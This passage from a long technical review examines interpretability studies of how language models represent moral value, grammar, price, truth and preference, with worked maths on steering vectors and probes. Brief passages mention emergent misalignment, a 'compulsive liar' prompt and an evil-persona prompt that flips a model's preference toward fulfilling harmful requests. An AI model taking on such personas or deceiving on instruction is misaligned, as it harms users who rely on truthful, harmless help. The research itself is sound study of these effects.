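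The causal evidence came from steering, in which the researchers added each vector to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model rated statements from a standard questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the foundation's vector raised its score and subtracting the vector lowered it, roughly in proportion to the strength. Steering at these strengths reduced general knowledge only a little. A combination of ten sparse features had a larger effect than the whole vector in 17 of 20 cases. However, the researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest positive response among those that met their standard for linearity, so the count of 68 means only that at least one layer behaved as expected in each of those combinations.

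They conclude that models separate moral content into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions" rather than a single scale of harm, and that this supports pluralist theories of morality. But their own pairwise comparisons look more like three groups than five independent dimensions. Loyalty and authority scores nearly coincide in all 14 models, with average gaps of 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations. Fairness is closer to authority than to care in 12 models, while sanctity is usually far from everything else. In the other study, loyalty and authority also had the highest cosine of any pair, measured in layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B.

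### How the contrast creates or removes a common component

One study emphasises what the foundations share and the other emphasises how they differ, but most of the disagreement comes from what each subtracts. Suppose the average activation for foundation f is

a_f = b + s + c_f

where b is common to all sentences, s is common to moral sentences, and c_f is specific to the foundation. A perfectly matched neutral twin removes b and leaves s + c_f. Now subtract the average of the other foundations instead:

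a_f − (average of the other a's) = c_f − (average of the other c's)

This removes the common component s, however large it was. If the researchers do this for every foundation, the resulting vectors add up to zero. When k vectors of equal length add up to zero, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/(k − 1), whatever the model represents. For five foundations, that average is −0.25.

Using a single neutral pool has the opposite effect. If the pool has a component n of its own, the difference for each foundation f is s + c_f − n, and the −n is the same for every foundation. The table shows the cosines for five foundations when s, n and the five c_f are orthogonal unit vectors.

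| What researchers subtract | Average cosine with a common component | Average cosine without one |
|---|---|---|
| A matched neutral twin | 0.50 | 0 |
| One shared neutral pool | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| The other foundations | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Only the matched twins give zero when there is nothing in common. The middle row also explains why six unrelated concepts reached 0.53 in Reblitz-Richardson's demonstration.

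All five foundation vectors use Social Norms as the reference category, so each includes whatever the foundations have in common that unconventional behaviour lacks, plus the peculiarities of the Social Norms vignettes. If a model represented only whether something is immoral, with no foundation-specific components, the five vectors would be identical, and each would still separate moral comments from non-moral ones. Their success on Reddit comments is therefore no evidence for the pluralist conclusion that they are distinct. That evidence comes from the pairwise comparisons, which remove the shared term s and so can't show whether a common component exists.

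The results are therefore compatible, because the foundations differ from one another, at least in three groups, and also share something that neutral text lacks. Likewise, subtracting the average of other thick words from each thick term would guarantee that the terms appear to have separate components, while comparing them all with one list of neutral words would make them look alike.

### Moral relevance and moral polarity

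The common component in the OLMo probes still might not represent the badness in *cruel*. A probe that separates moral from neutral sentences could respond to moral relevance (whether a sentence raises a moral issue) rather than polarity (whether the act is good or bad). For example, rescuing a child and abandoning one are equally relevant to care but have opposite polarity.

Let x be the direction of relevance and y the direction from bad to good. Relative to a neutral sentence, a virtue then contributes x + y and a vice x − y. If a proportion q of the moral sentences describe vices, their average contribution is

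x + (1 − 2q) y

If the sentences describe equal numbers of virtues and vices, polarity cancels and the common component is only relevance. If they all describe vices, the common component combines relevance and badness, and the probe doesn't show how much each contributes. In either case, a cosine of 0.26 doesn't measure how much polarity the foundations share.

It is unclear which case applies. The published example, "She betrayed the woman", describes a vice, and both of Reblitz-Richardson's papers label the sentences only as moral. The documentation for the accompanying software, *DeepSteer* on PyPI, includes a sentence expressing approval of protecting people, "Protecting children from abuse is essential", as an example of text about care. But that sentence illustrates a tool for mixing training text, so it doesn't establish what the probing pairs contain.

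Some evidence suggests that relevance makes up a good part of these directions. In OLMo-2 1B, the foundation directions score the dilemmas above their neutral twins more than 95% of the time, although a dilemma has no clear polarity. For example, the nurse's act is kind but disobedient. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the nurse's dilemma also mentions agony, which a direction for badness might respond to.

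Evidence from the 14-model study also suggests that the vectors track relevance to a moral concept more than badness. In Qwen2.5-7B, the features aligned with the care vector include one for bullying and coercion and another, in a later layer, for empathy and compassion. A vector for badness should align with the first but not the second. In the steering results, adding the care vector makes models agree more strongly that care is important, even though the vector comes from descriptions of people causing harm. This is easier to explain if the vector makes harm and suffering more prominent in the model's processing than if it mainly makes things seem bad.

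The researchers checked whether a single negative valence direction could explain their vectors. They scored the vignettes with VADER, which rates text using a sentiment dictionary, and found that moral vignettes were not generally more negative than Social Norms ones. But the loyalty vignettes had the most positive average score, +0.21, even though they describe disloyalty. VADER evidently measured how friendly the vocabulary was (words like *team* or *friend* may have raised the score) rather than how the act was evaluated, so a shared direction for wrongness could still be present.

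### A probe for good against bad acts

Reblitz-Richardson's earlier paper contains a better test of polarity, although its purpose was to find out when models learn to combine words into a moral meaning. It uses 200 pairs of sentences that share a main verb and are both about morality, but only one sentence in each pair describes a good act. In one pair, someone lies to her parents either "to protect her younger brother" or "to humiliate" him. In another, someone gives his last loaf of bread to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. Moral relevance is similar in both sentences, so it mostly cancels out when they are compared.

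The pairs come in four types, which vary the motive for an act, its target, its consequences, or the roles of the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types and tested it on the fourth. In OLMo-2 1B, accuracy averaged 84.8% and was at least 80% for every type. A classifier that only counts words reached 59.8%. So one direction distinguishes good from bad across quite different kinds of act, as we would expect if there were a shared evaluative component.

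Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model works out moral value from context instead of looking up individual words. The comparison with word counting doesn't fully support this. A word-counting classifier treats *humiliate* and *hurt* as unrelated symbols, so it can't apply what it learns about one to the other. A language model already represents both as unpleasant, so a probe could succeed by detecting unpleasant words. The dataset excludes 47 strongly valenced words such as *murder*, but it keeps *humiliate*, *hurt* and *deprive*, which are clearly negative. Pairs such as the hungry and the wealthy stranger are harder to explain this way, because *hungry* is the less pleasant word but belongs to the better act. Accuracy on such pairs alone would help to show whether the direction represents moral goodness or general valence.

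The experiment also does not measure specific components, since a probe can succeed on a new type of pair by using the common component alone. To measure both components, researchers could give each foundation a virtue, a vice and a neutral sentence with the same structure, such as "She comforted the woman", "She tormented the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Subtracting the vice sentence's representation from the virtue sentence's would remove relevance and leave polarity, along with the descriptive difference between comforting and tormenting. The cosines between these differences for care, loyalty and the other foundations would be much closer to the quantity that the hypotheses about thick terms describe.

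## Experiments that vary moral, grammatical and economic value independently

Different kinds of badness usually occur together in ordinary writing. To separate them, Seong Hah Cho, Junyi Li and Anna Leshinskaya wrote sentences for *Value Entanglement* in which moral goodness varies independently of grammar or price. If good deeds shared a direction even with good grammar, we would expect *generous* and *right* to share it too. But *generous* and *right* could share a direction that grammar doesn't, because both are terms of moral praise.

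### Crossing two kinds of value

The researchers wrote 17 first-person scenarios, seven about good acts, three about neutral acts and seven about bad acts. The first set of sentences contains four versions of each scenario with progressively more grammatical errors, for a total of 68 sentences. One group of people rated the sentences for morality and another rated them for grammar, both on a scale from −10 to +10. For example, "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" eventually becomes "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". Between these two versions, the average grammar rating falls from 8.88 to −7.00, while the moral rating falls only from 9.05 to 8.66. Across all 68 sentences, the two ratings are almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05).

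In a few items, the grammatical change did not work as intended. Changing "sold" to "sell" in a sentence about counterfeit cancer medication was treated as an error, but people rated the result slightly more grammatical than the original. Another sentence, once made ungrammatical, seems to describe someone threatening their own family, and its moral rating drops from 5.35 to 2.09.

The second set keeps the grammar correct and adds an irrelevant object at one of four price levels. For example, the person selling counterfeit medication stands next to a wall clock, which may be a $25 IKEA model or a $56,250 Patek Philippe. The researchers compared the models' price ratings with retail prices instead of human ratings, so they can show that a model's estimates are wrong, but not that people would do better with the same sentences.

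### Moral content affects the other ratings

In Qwen2.5 7B, moral and grammar ratings of the same sentences have a correlation of 0.46, or 0.48 in the paper's revised version. The model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning children. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in drought-stricken villages, even though the sentence contains a small error.

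The revised version covers more than 30 models. The table shows correlations for some of them.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Price ratings and the model's moral ratings | Price ratings and actual prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
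| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Moral ratings correlated significantly with grammar ratings in 11 models and with price ratings in 19. In two small closed models, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they correlated significantly with price ratings but not with grammar ratings. In the larger closed models and some open ones, including GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, they correlated significantly with neither.

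Moral value affects the models' ratings of grammar and economic value, but their moral ratings hardly depend on grammar or price and agree closely with people's (r = 0.91 or higher). If the moral and grammatical ratings came from a single shared direction, bad grammar would lower the moral ratings too.

For Qwen2.5 7B, this one-way influence accounts for essentially the whole correlation. The model's moral ratings correlate at 0.97 with human moral ratings and 0.06 with human grammar ratings, while its grammar ratings correlate at 0.45 and 0.72. Because the human ratings are nearly unrelated to each other, the correlation we should expect between the model's two ratings is about

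0.97 × 0.45 + 0.06 × 0.72 ≈ 0.48

which matches the observed value, so there is no need to suppose that the ratings share anything else.

The table also shows that Gemma 3 27B mixes morality into grammar but not significantly into price, while Qwen3 14B does the reverse. This is another problem for a single axis, because one axis for every kind of goodness should mix morality into both.

The models also contain more information about price than these ratings show. When Qwen2.5 7B rated the objects without the moral scenarios, its ratings correlated with actual prices at 0.78.

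The correlations depend heavily on the prompt. After asking the models to reason step by step before rating, the researchers found no significant correlation between morality and grammar in any of the 11 models, and the correlation between morality and economic value remained significant in only four of 19. Defining economic value as market price lowered its correlation with morality in OLMo 3.1 32B from 0.89 to 0.01, so that model may have misread a question about an object's "value". But adding a few rated examples raised the correlation between morality and grammar in ten of the 11 models. The top-rated grammar example describes children playing happily in a garden, which may have led the models to rate cheerful content higher.

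### Directions for morality and grammar

Cho and colleagues computed a direction for each kind of value at every layer of the open models, using the difference in mean activations at the last token across 48 contrasting pairs. They then projected the 68 test sentences onto these directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between moral and grammar projections peaks at 0.75 in layer 21. At that layer, a sentence's position along the moral direction depends on its morality but not significantly on its grammar. Its position along the grammar direction depends on both, but more on morality.

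The correlation can't be due to good deeds appearing in better grammar, because the design rules that out. But it doesn't follow that the two directions are nearly parallel. Suppose activations vary three times as much with morality as with grammar, and the moral direction u and the grammar direction w have a cosine of only 0.3. With M and G for a sentence's moral and grammatical quality, each scaled to have a variance of 1, the relevant part of the activation is

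h = 3M u + G w

and the projections are

moral projection = 3M + 0.3G
grammar projection = 0.9M + G

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the moral and grammar projections have a correlation of 0.74. The grammar projection correlates at 0.67 with moral quality, while the moral projection correlates at only 0.10 with grammatical quality. A modest overlap between directions of unequal strength can therefore produce both the high correlation and the asymmetry. A stronger moral signal is plausible because the scenarios range from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd.

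The evidence from the other models is less clear. One table in the appendix shows that the grammar direction in Gemma-2 9B responds strongly to grammar at layer 20, but another shows no significant response at the same layer. If the second table is right, the direction was not measuring grammar there, and its correlation with morality is little evidence of how the model relates the two. The appendix also lists the ungrammatical sentences as the "positive" examples. This is probably a labelling mistake, because otherwise a positive correlation would mean that the model represents good deeds as similar to ungrammatical sentences.

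The examples used to find the moral direction affect what it can show about thick terms such as *brave*. The good acts listed in the appendix include smuggling water into a war zone, running into a burning building and standing between a gunman and a civilian. The bad acts include setting off a nuclear device, releasing nanobots and engineering a virus. The direction may therefore reflect a good deal of personal courage at one end and technological mass destruction at the other. It is partly a direction for *brave*, and the experiment doesn't separate bravery from thin moral goodness.

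The researchers also built directions from adjectives, using embeddings from OpenAI and Google. In OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the moral and grammar directions correlate at 0.58, while each correlates at only 0.04 with a control direction for physical movement. The moral list mixes thin phrases such as "morally wrong" with thicker ones such as "very conscientious" and "without honor". This method comes close to comparing evaluative words, but it averages over each list, so it can't show how *conscientious* relates to *wrong*. Some of the similarity might also come from negation, since the negative words include both *unethical* and *ungrammatical*.

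### A correlation that changes sign

The correlation between price and morality goes from positive to negative. In Qwen2.5 7B, it is 0.37 in layer 9 and −0.80 in layer 17. It goes from 0.25 to −0.47 in Gemma-2 9B and from 0.33 to −0.56 in Mistral-Small 24B.

The sign of the correlation is meaningful because the researchers always subtracted cheap from expensive and bad from good. If price and morality shared one axis of goodness, the correlation should be strongly positive in every layer. A correlation of −0.80 could still come from a shared axis, but with immoral acts and expensive objects at the same end.

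Being expensive is also not clearly a way of being good. People often use *expensive* as a complaint, and they usually use *affordable* as praise. The negative correlation might mean that the model represents high prices as bad in its middle layers. Alternatively, the price direction may contain something besides price. The expensive examples include a superyacht and a Beverly Hills mansion, and the cheap ones include a paper airplane, a rocking horse and a camping tent. A sentence about adopting three orphaned siblings may share more subject matter with the rocking horse example than with the superyacht example.

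The positive correlations are weaker evidence than the negative ones. The 68 sentences come from 17 scenarios, and the four versions of each have nearly the same moral content. With 17 independent observations, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the usual 5% level, compared with 0.24 for 68. None of the early positive values reaches 0.48, but −0.80 and −0.56 exceed it in magnitude. However, those two are the most extreme values from dozens of layers.

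Luxury brands might differ from cheap ones in how often people write about them, so the researchers replaced the branded items with generic descriptions and computed a new price direction. The highest positive correlation between morality and price rose to 0.78 in Qwen2.5 7B, this time in layer 27, and from 0.15 to 0.95 in Gemma-2 9B. Familiarity with brands therefore doesn't explain the result. But the result depends heavily on which examples are used to compute the price direction. The old and new directions have an average cosine of only 0.47, and in Gemma it is 0.18 at the layer with the correlation of 0.95.

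Instruction training can also change the sign of the correlation between moral and price projections. At one layer of Mistral-Small 24B, the correlation differs by 1.31 between the base model and the instruction-tuned one. Because this difference is greater than 1, the correlation must be positive in one model and negative in the other.

### Removing and reversing the moral direction

Ablating the moral direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68 on a separate set of 464 scenarios, so the model uses this direction for moral judgement. But the ablation also made its grammar ratings more accurate, and it raised the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 in the best layer.

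If all three kinds of value shared a single axis, removing the moral direction should have damaged the other ratings. Partly overlapping directions explain the improvement better. In the example above, ablating u removes the moral content but leaves a grammar projection of 0.91G, so most of the information about grammar survives.

However, the researchers relied mainly on what they call double ablation, which subtracts the projection twice:

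h′ = h − 2(h · v̂) v̂

This reverses the projection instead of removing it. A sentence at +3 moves to −3, so the moral information is still there with the opposite sign. In the example, the grammar projection becomes

0.82G − 0.9M

Moral content distorts this projection as much as before, but in the opposite direction, and the projection's correlation with grammatical quality falls slightly, from 0.74 to 0.67. If simple overlap explained the effect, double ablation should therefore have made grammar ratings a little worse, but they improved. One possible reason is that moral content also affects the ratings through other directions or layers, and the reversed signal cancels some of that influence.

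Double ablation may also push activations outside their normal range, as strong steering can. For example, if every sentence has a projection between 2 and 6, double ablation moves them all to between −6 and −2. The researchers tried to rule out general disruption by counting a change only if it was larger than the change in a control task, in which the model rated the sizes of animals. They prefer double ablation because its effects were more consistent and selective, but they report that ordinary ablation also improved grammar ratings in the same layers. The ordinary ablation result is better evidence because it doesn't depend on reversing the projections.

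Ablating the grammar direction made grammar ratings less accurate and, in some layers, made moral ratings slightly more accurate. Ablating the price direction had no consistent effect, perhaps because the price ratings were already inaccurate.

### Pleasantness and rarity

Good deeds are generally pleasant to read about and terrible ones unpleasant, so the models might be responding to valence in general rather than to morality. To test this, the researchers wrote two further sets about morally neutral events, such as sinking into a hot bath or finding a decomposing rat behind a cupboard. In the 11 models whose grammar ratings had correlated with morality, the average correlation with pleasantness was less than half as large, and it was significant only in Gemma 3 4B.

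Pleasantness mattered for price in eight of the 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between pleasantness and price ratings was 0.85, higher than the 0.73 for morality. The "moral" interference with price in this model, which has the most detailed activation and ablation results, may therefore be largely a response to anything pleasant or unpleasant.

The researchers then tried to separate pleasantness from morality within the same sentences. In one version of a scenario, a market trader has a miserable morning but runs after a customer to return an overpayment. In another, the trader sells out by noon and keeps the extra money. This lowered the correlation between pleasantness and morality, as rated by Claude Opus 4.8, from 1.00 to 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set. Morality was still mixed into both grammar and price in Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.46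 respectively after adjusting for pleasantness.

Cho and colleagues conclude that the effect reflects moral value specifically. This conclusion is reasonable for grammar, but a decomposing rat is much less disturbing than an attack on a crowd, and the narrower range could account for some of the difference. For price, the conclusion is too strong in several models, including Qwen2.5 7B.

Rarity is easier to rule out as an explanation for the correlation between grammar and moral ratings. The model might give low ratings to both ungrammatical sentences and descriptions of atrocities because they are unusual. Perplexity measures this rarity, and is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity had a correlation of −0.59 with grammar ratings but only −0.15 with moral ratings, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.49 after adjusting for perplexity.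 It was still 0.40 in a new set of sentences with perplexity matched across the levels of grammar.

### Validity, plausibility and pleasure

A similar bias appears with two epistemic values, validity and truth. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, gave ten models short arguments that varied in both validity and the truth of the conclusion. For example, "All canines are cats" and "All canines are dogs" validly imply the false conclusion that some dogs are cats. Qwen2.5-32B recognised as valid all the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false ones. Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the bias, as it did for grammar and price.

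The directions for validity and plausibility (whether a statement is true in the real world) have average cosines of 0.53 to 0.64. Adding either direction changed judgements of the other property. Models in which the two directions were more closely aligned also showed a stronger bias. These results are better evidence of overlap than correlated projections, and they connect the overlap to behaviour.

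The validity direction had a cosine of −0.12 to −0.17 with a direction for harmlessness, so a single direction for valid, true and harmless is unlikely. The overlap between the directions for *valid* and *true* may partly reflect a tendency to answer affirmatively, because steering worked only in late layers, close to the model's answer, and Bertolazzi and colleagues computed the directions from the model's own answers.

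Leshinskaya and Chakroff (2023), in *Value as Semantic Embedding*, tried to separate pleasure from morality in GPT-3.5 embeddings. These are harder to tell apart than validity and harmlessness. Their framework treats each kind of value as a quantity readable from a text's embedding. There seems to be no comparable crossed experiment on beauty, which would be useful because *elegant* and *hideous* are thick terms with no obvious moral content.

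### One axis, overlapping axes or leakage

A single axis for all goodness is the least likely explanation of the results in *Value Entanglement*. It can't account for the one-way influence on ratings, the negative correlation with price, or the improvement after the moral direction is ablated.

Partly overlapping axes explain more of the results. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that moving a token along one semantic direction also changes other features, in proportion to the cosine between the directions. If the moral signal is also strong, this overlap would produce much of the interference with grammar. Overlap explains the price results less well, because it would have to change sign between layers. It also explains less well why performance improves after double ablation.

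The remaining possibility is that the moral content of a sentence affects almost any rating a model gives, whether or not the underlying directions overlap. A model might start from an overall assessment of the sentence and adjust too little for the specific question. This would explain why step-by-step reasoning helps so much, and why different models mix morality into different ratings. It would help to test this with ratings unrelated to value, such as how many people a sentence mentions or how far its events are from the sea. If moral content also affected those ratings, the problem would not be specific to ratings of value. The animal-size control doesn't address this because its prompts contain no moral scenarios.

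Overlap and leakage could both contribute, and the balance probably differs between models. Cho and colleagues also suggest that overlapping value directions could help explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in other ways. They have not yet tested this.

The experiment makes it less plausible that thick terms share a single axis for every kind of praise and criticism, so *well-written* and *generous* probably don't get all their evaluative force from the same axis. *Cruel* and *wrong* still could, because both are moral criticisms and the experiment treats morality as one dimension.

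## Steering experiments on judgement and preference

A model could represent *cruel* as a criticism and still favour cruel acts. A direction for the word's evaluative meaning should therefore keep *cruel* at its negative end whatever the model prefers, while a direction for the model's own stance should change when its preferences change. Researchers have found several directions that affect what a model endorses or chooses, and most seem to represent stance.

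### An axis from opinions on contested topics

Lu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B for its opinion on 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model either answered A for support or B for opposition, or gave a rating from 0 to 9. The researchers derived their axis from the A/B answers to 134 of the statements. At layer 28 of 48, the first principal component of the last-token activations accounted for 26.3% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decisions. No other component had a correlation above 0.3 in either direction.

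They then steered along this axis while models judged the sentiment of news headlines. In all eight models tested, which have 3 to 72 billion parameters, steering towards "support" made the judgements more positive, whether the model answered with a letter or a rating. The regression coefficients for Qwen2.5-14B are 0.73 for letters and 0.84 for ratings. A score between 0 and 1 can't have a slope above 0.68 over the range of strengths they used, so the coefficients are presumably standardised. They show that the effect was consistent, but not how far the judgements moved.

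Steering also changed the model's opinions on the original statements, but this result is less informative because Lu and colleagues had chosen the range of steering strengths so that average support would rise steadily across it.

### Nearly identical scores from different vectors

To compare this axis with valence, Lu and colleagues had the model classify single words as positive or negative, and took the first principal component of those activations as a valence axis. The words' projections onto the two axes had a correlation of 0.964. When the model instead classified statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'" as right or wrong, the correlation was 0.995. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model represents what is good and what is true on a shared dimension, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis.

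The vectors themselves are much less similar. In Qwen2.5-14B, the entries of the judgement axis have a correlation of 0.556 with those of the valence axis and 0.640 with those of the truth axis. For vectors this long, these correlations are practically the same as cosine similarities.

The gap follows from how they chose the comparison axes. Let u be the judgement axis and w the valence axis, both of length 1, and let C be the covariance matrix of the word activations. Because w is the first principal component of those same activations, Cw = λw, where λ is the variance along w. The earlier formula for the correlation between projections then becomes

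correlation = (u · w) √[λ / (u · Cu)]

The judgement and valence axes have a cosine of 0.556, but the words' scores on the two axes have a correlation of 0.964. About 69% of the judgement axis's squared length lies outside the valence axis, but that part contributes only 7% of the variance in the words' judgement scores because the activations hardly vary along it. A correlation near 1 is therefore easy to get when one of the axes is the main direction of variation in the data.

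The table gives both measures for all eight models. The last column compares the judgement axis with the axis from a version of the same opinion task in which the model gave ratings instead of letters.

| Model | Valence: projections | Valence: vectors | Truth: projections | Truth: vectors | Same task with ratings: vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.991 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.748 |
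| Mistral 7B | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 | 0.743 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.992 | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.755 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.993 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.511 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.861 | 0.473 | 0.994 | 0.526 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.950 | 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.779 |

All these similarities are far above chance, but the axes overlap only partly. The shared part ranges from 11% of the squared length for valence in Mistral to 65% for truth in Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen2.5-3B, the judgement axis is closer to the axis for alphabetical facts than to the axis for the same opinions given as ratings, so the form of the answer can evidently matter as much as the subject.

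### The word list

The paper describes the valence axis as built from 80 words, but the supplement lists 80 pairs of opposites in four groups, so it is unclear which words were used. The table shows a selection, and its division between thin and thick words is approximate.

| Group | Thin or nearly thin | Thick |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | good/evil, righteous/wicked, moral/immoral | kind/cruel, loyal/treacherous, honest/deceptive, fair/unfair, tolerant/harsh |
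| Usefulness | advantage/disadvantage, beneficial/harmful | thrifty/wasteful, efficient/inefficient |
| Knowledge | correct/incorrect | rigorous/careless, objective/biased |
| Feeling | positive/negative, favorable/unfavorable | grateful/resentful, trusting/suspicious |

Many of the other pairs are emotions, such as *happy* and *sad*, or mostly descriptive, such as *predictable* and *unpredictable*. The list omits *brave* and *generous*, as well as *bad*, *right* and *wrong*. It still contains more thick terms than the set of film-review adjectives used by Tigges and colleagues.

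Lu and colleagues also used the pairs in a steering experiment. Each prompt was a string of Xs followed by the two words joined by "or", and they tested both orders. Steering towards support made the model favour the positive word. Steering had no significant effect on 20 neutral pairs such as *banana* and *apple*, so it doesn't just disturb choices between words in general.

The paper reports one average for all 80 valenced pairs. In more than a third of them, one word is the other with a negative prefix, and several others, such as *true* and *false*, are common answers to questions. The average could be high even if steering hardly affected the choice between *kind* and *cruel*. Similarly, most of the 0.964 correlation could come from the gap between positive and negative words, and it wouldn't reveal a modest difference between *cruel* and *evil*.

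### Does the axis represent the coming answer?

Lu and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The axis might therefore represent the answer the model is about to give rather than value. In the word task, for instance, *cruel* and *evil* both require the answer "Negative", so their activations at that token could be similar even if the model represents the words differently.

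The alphabet task gives this objection some support. In seven of the eight models, positions along the axis predict the model's own answers better than they predict the truth. Gemma-2-9B got only 51% of the statements right, which is no better than guessing, and the axis predicted its answers with an AUC of 1.000 but the truth with an AUC of 0.706. The exception is Qwen2.5-72B, which answered 78% correctly. Its axis predicted the truth (0.999) better than the model's answers (0.938), so in that model, at least, the axis can't represent only the answer.

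The axis doesn't just make one particular token more likely, because the answers were A and B in one task, M and N in another, and digits or words in others. Position doesn't explain the results either, because the instructions for ratings mention the negative end first and the word-pair experiment used both orders. The positive answer came first in all the A/B, M/N and right/wrong prompts, so those results alone could mean that steering favours the first option.

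Steering also changes what the model writes before it answers. When asked whether *ice* comes before *house* in the alphabet, Qwen2.5-32B without steering wrote that *i* comes after *h* and answered "wrong". With strong steering towards assent, it wrote that *i* comes before *h* and answered "right". When Qwen2.5-14B evaluated claims such as "Aliens have visited Earth" in its own words, steering moved its arguments and conclusions towards agreement.

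So the axis represents something more abstract than the next token, but that could still be general agreement rather than goodness. Lu and colleagues partly accept this. The "assent" in their name for the axis refers to the model's agreement with a claim, which they say mainly reflects its internal confidence and not whether the claim is correct.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show that asking a model to judge a statement can considerably change the direction that separates true statements from false ones. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", with and without a question about whether the statement was correct. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two probes for simple facts were almost at right angles. Probes trained with differently worded questions were closely aligned, even when the answer options were "true"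 or "false" for one question and "yes" or "no" for another.

The word "Answer" at the end of the prompt seems to cause much of this. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped that word, the direction stayed close to the one for the bare statement. When they kept "Answer" but replaced the question with an instruction to read the sentence, or with random words, the direction also changed, though less. Preparing to answer therefore appears to matter more than reading a question about truth.

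Asking the model for a verdict also made probes transfer better between tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to simple facts when the model only read the statements. When the prompt included a question, the probe's average AUC on those facts was 0.96. These experiments concern truth, not valence, but they suggest that some of the unity of the Valence-Assent Axis could come from the request for an answer.

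The word task never pairs an affirmative answer with a negative word, so it doesn't distinguish a direction for assent from a direction for valence. Asking the model whether *cruel* is a criticism could distinguish them. The right answer is "yes", so the activation should lie towards the positive end if the direction represents assent and towards the negative end if it represents valence.

### A preference vector from choices between tasks

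Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, use choices instead of verdicts. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a story to write, and recorded which one the model chose to complete. From these choices they calculated a utility μ for each of 6,000 tasks. An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula:

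probability of choosing A over B = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so equal utilities give a probability of 50% and a difference of 1 gives 84%.

They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activation at the end of a prompt containing only that task. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen.

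The probe might have learned descriptive facts, such as that a task is a maths problem and that the model tends to choose maths. To test this, Gilg and colleagues left out one topic at a time during training. The correlations on the left-out topics were still 0.834 and 0.872. A probe trained on embeddings of the tasks from a separate text encoder did worse than either.

Changing the model's preference while keeping the task the same provides stronger evidence. After an instruction such as "You adore cheese", tasks about cheese score higher on the probe, and the shift in score correlates closely with the shift in the model's choices (r ≈ 0.95). The word *cheese* has no fixed evaluative meaning, so the preference vector must reflect something the model takes from the context.

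The preference vector affects Gemma's choices, as the emotion vectors shifted Claude's preferences. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. The chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to 99% as the strength increased from −6% to +6% of the typical activation length. Random directions had no effect. The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, for tasks the model was already undecided between.

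The same kind of steering had much less effect on Qwen than on Gemma. It moved Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, although the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. Much stronger steering didn't produce an effect like the one in Gemma.

### True statements and liars

The preference vector also separates true from false statements. Gilg and colleagues prompted the models to output true and false statements that were within the models' knowledge, without asking for a judgement. True statements scored higher on the vector on average, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random true statement scores higher than a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen.

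This partly answers the objection about upcoming answers, because the model isn't asked whether anything is right or wrong. But it doesn't show that the model represents truth and goodness as the same thing, since the model may simply have a low preference for tasks that involve saying something false. When a prompt described Gemma as a compulsive liar, the difference reversed, from +1.9 to −1.84, so whether true statements fall at the positive end of the direction depends on context.

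The reversal seen when a prompt tells the model to lie is inconclusive, because the text encoder's score for true and false statements also changes sign under that prompt. A sufficiently good encoder can represent how an instruction bears on a statement without having preferences of its own. The experiment with an evil persona is more informative because the encoder doesn't show the same reversal there.

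### The reversal under an evil persona

Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and gave Gemma a written response that fulfilled each request. They read the preference vector at the end of the response. They tested Gemma without a persona prompt and with one describing Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and is disgusted by constructive work.

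| Harmful score minus harmless score | No persona | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
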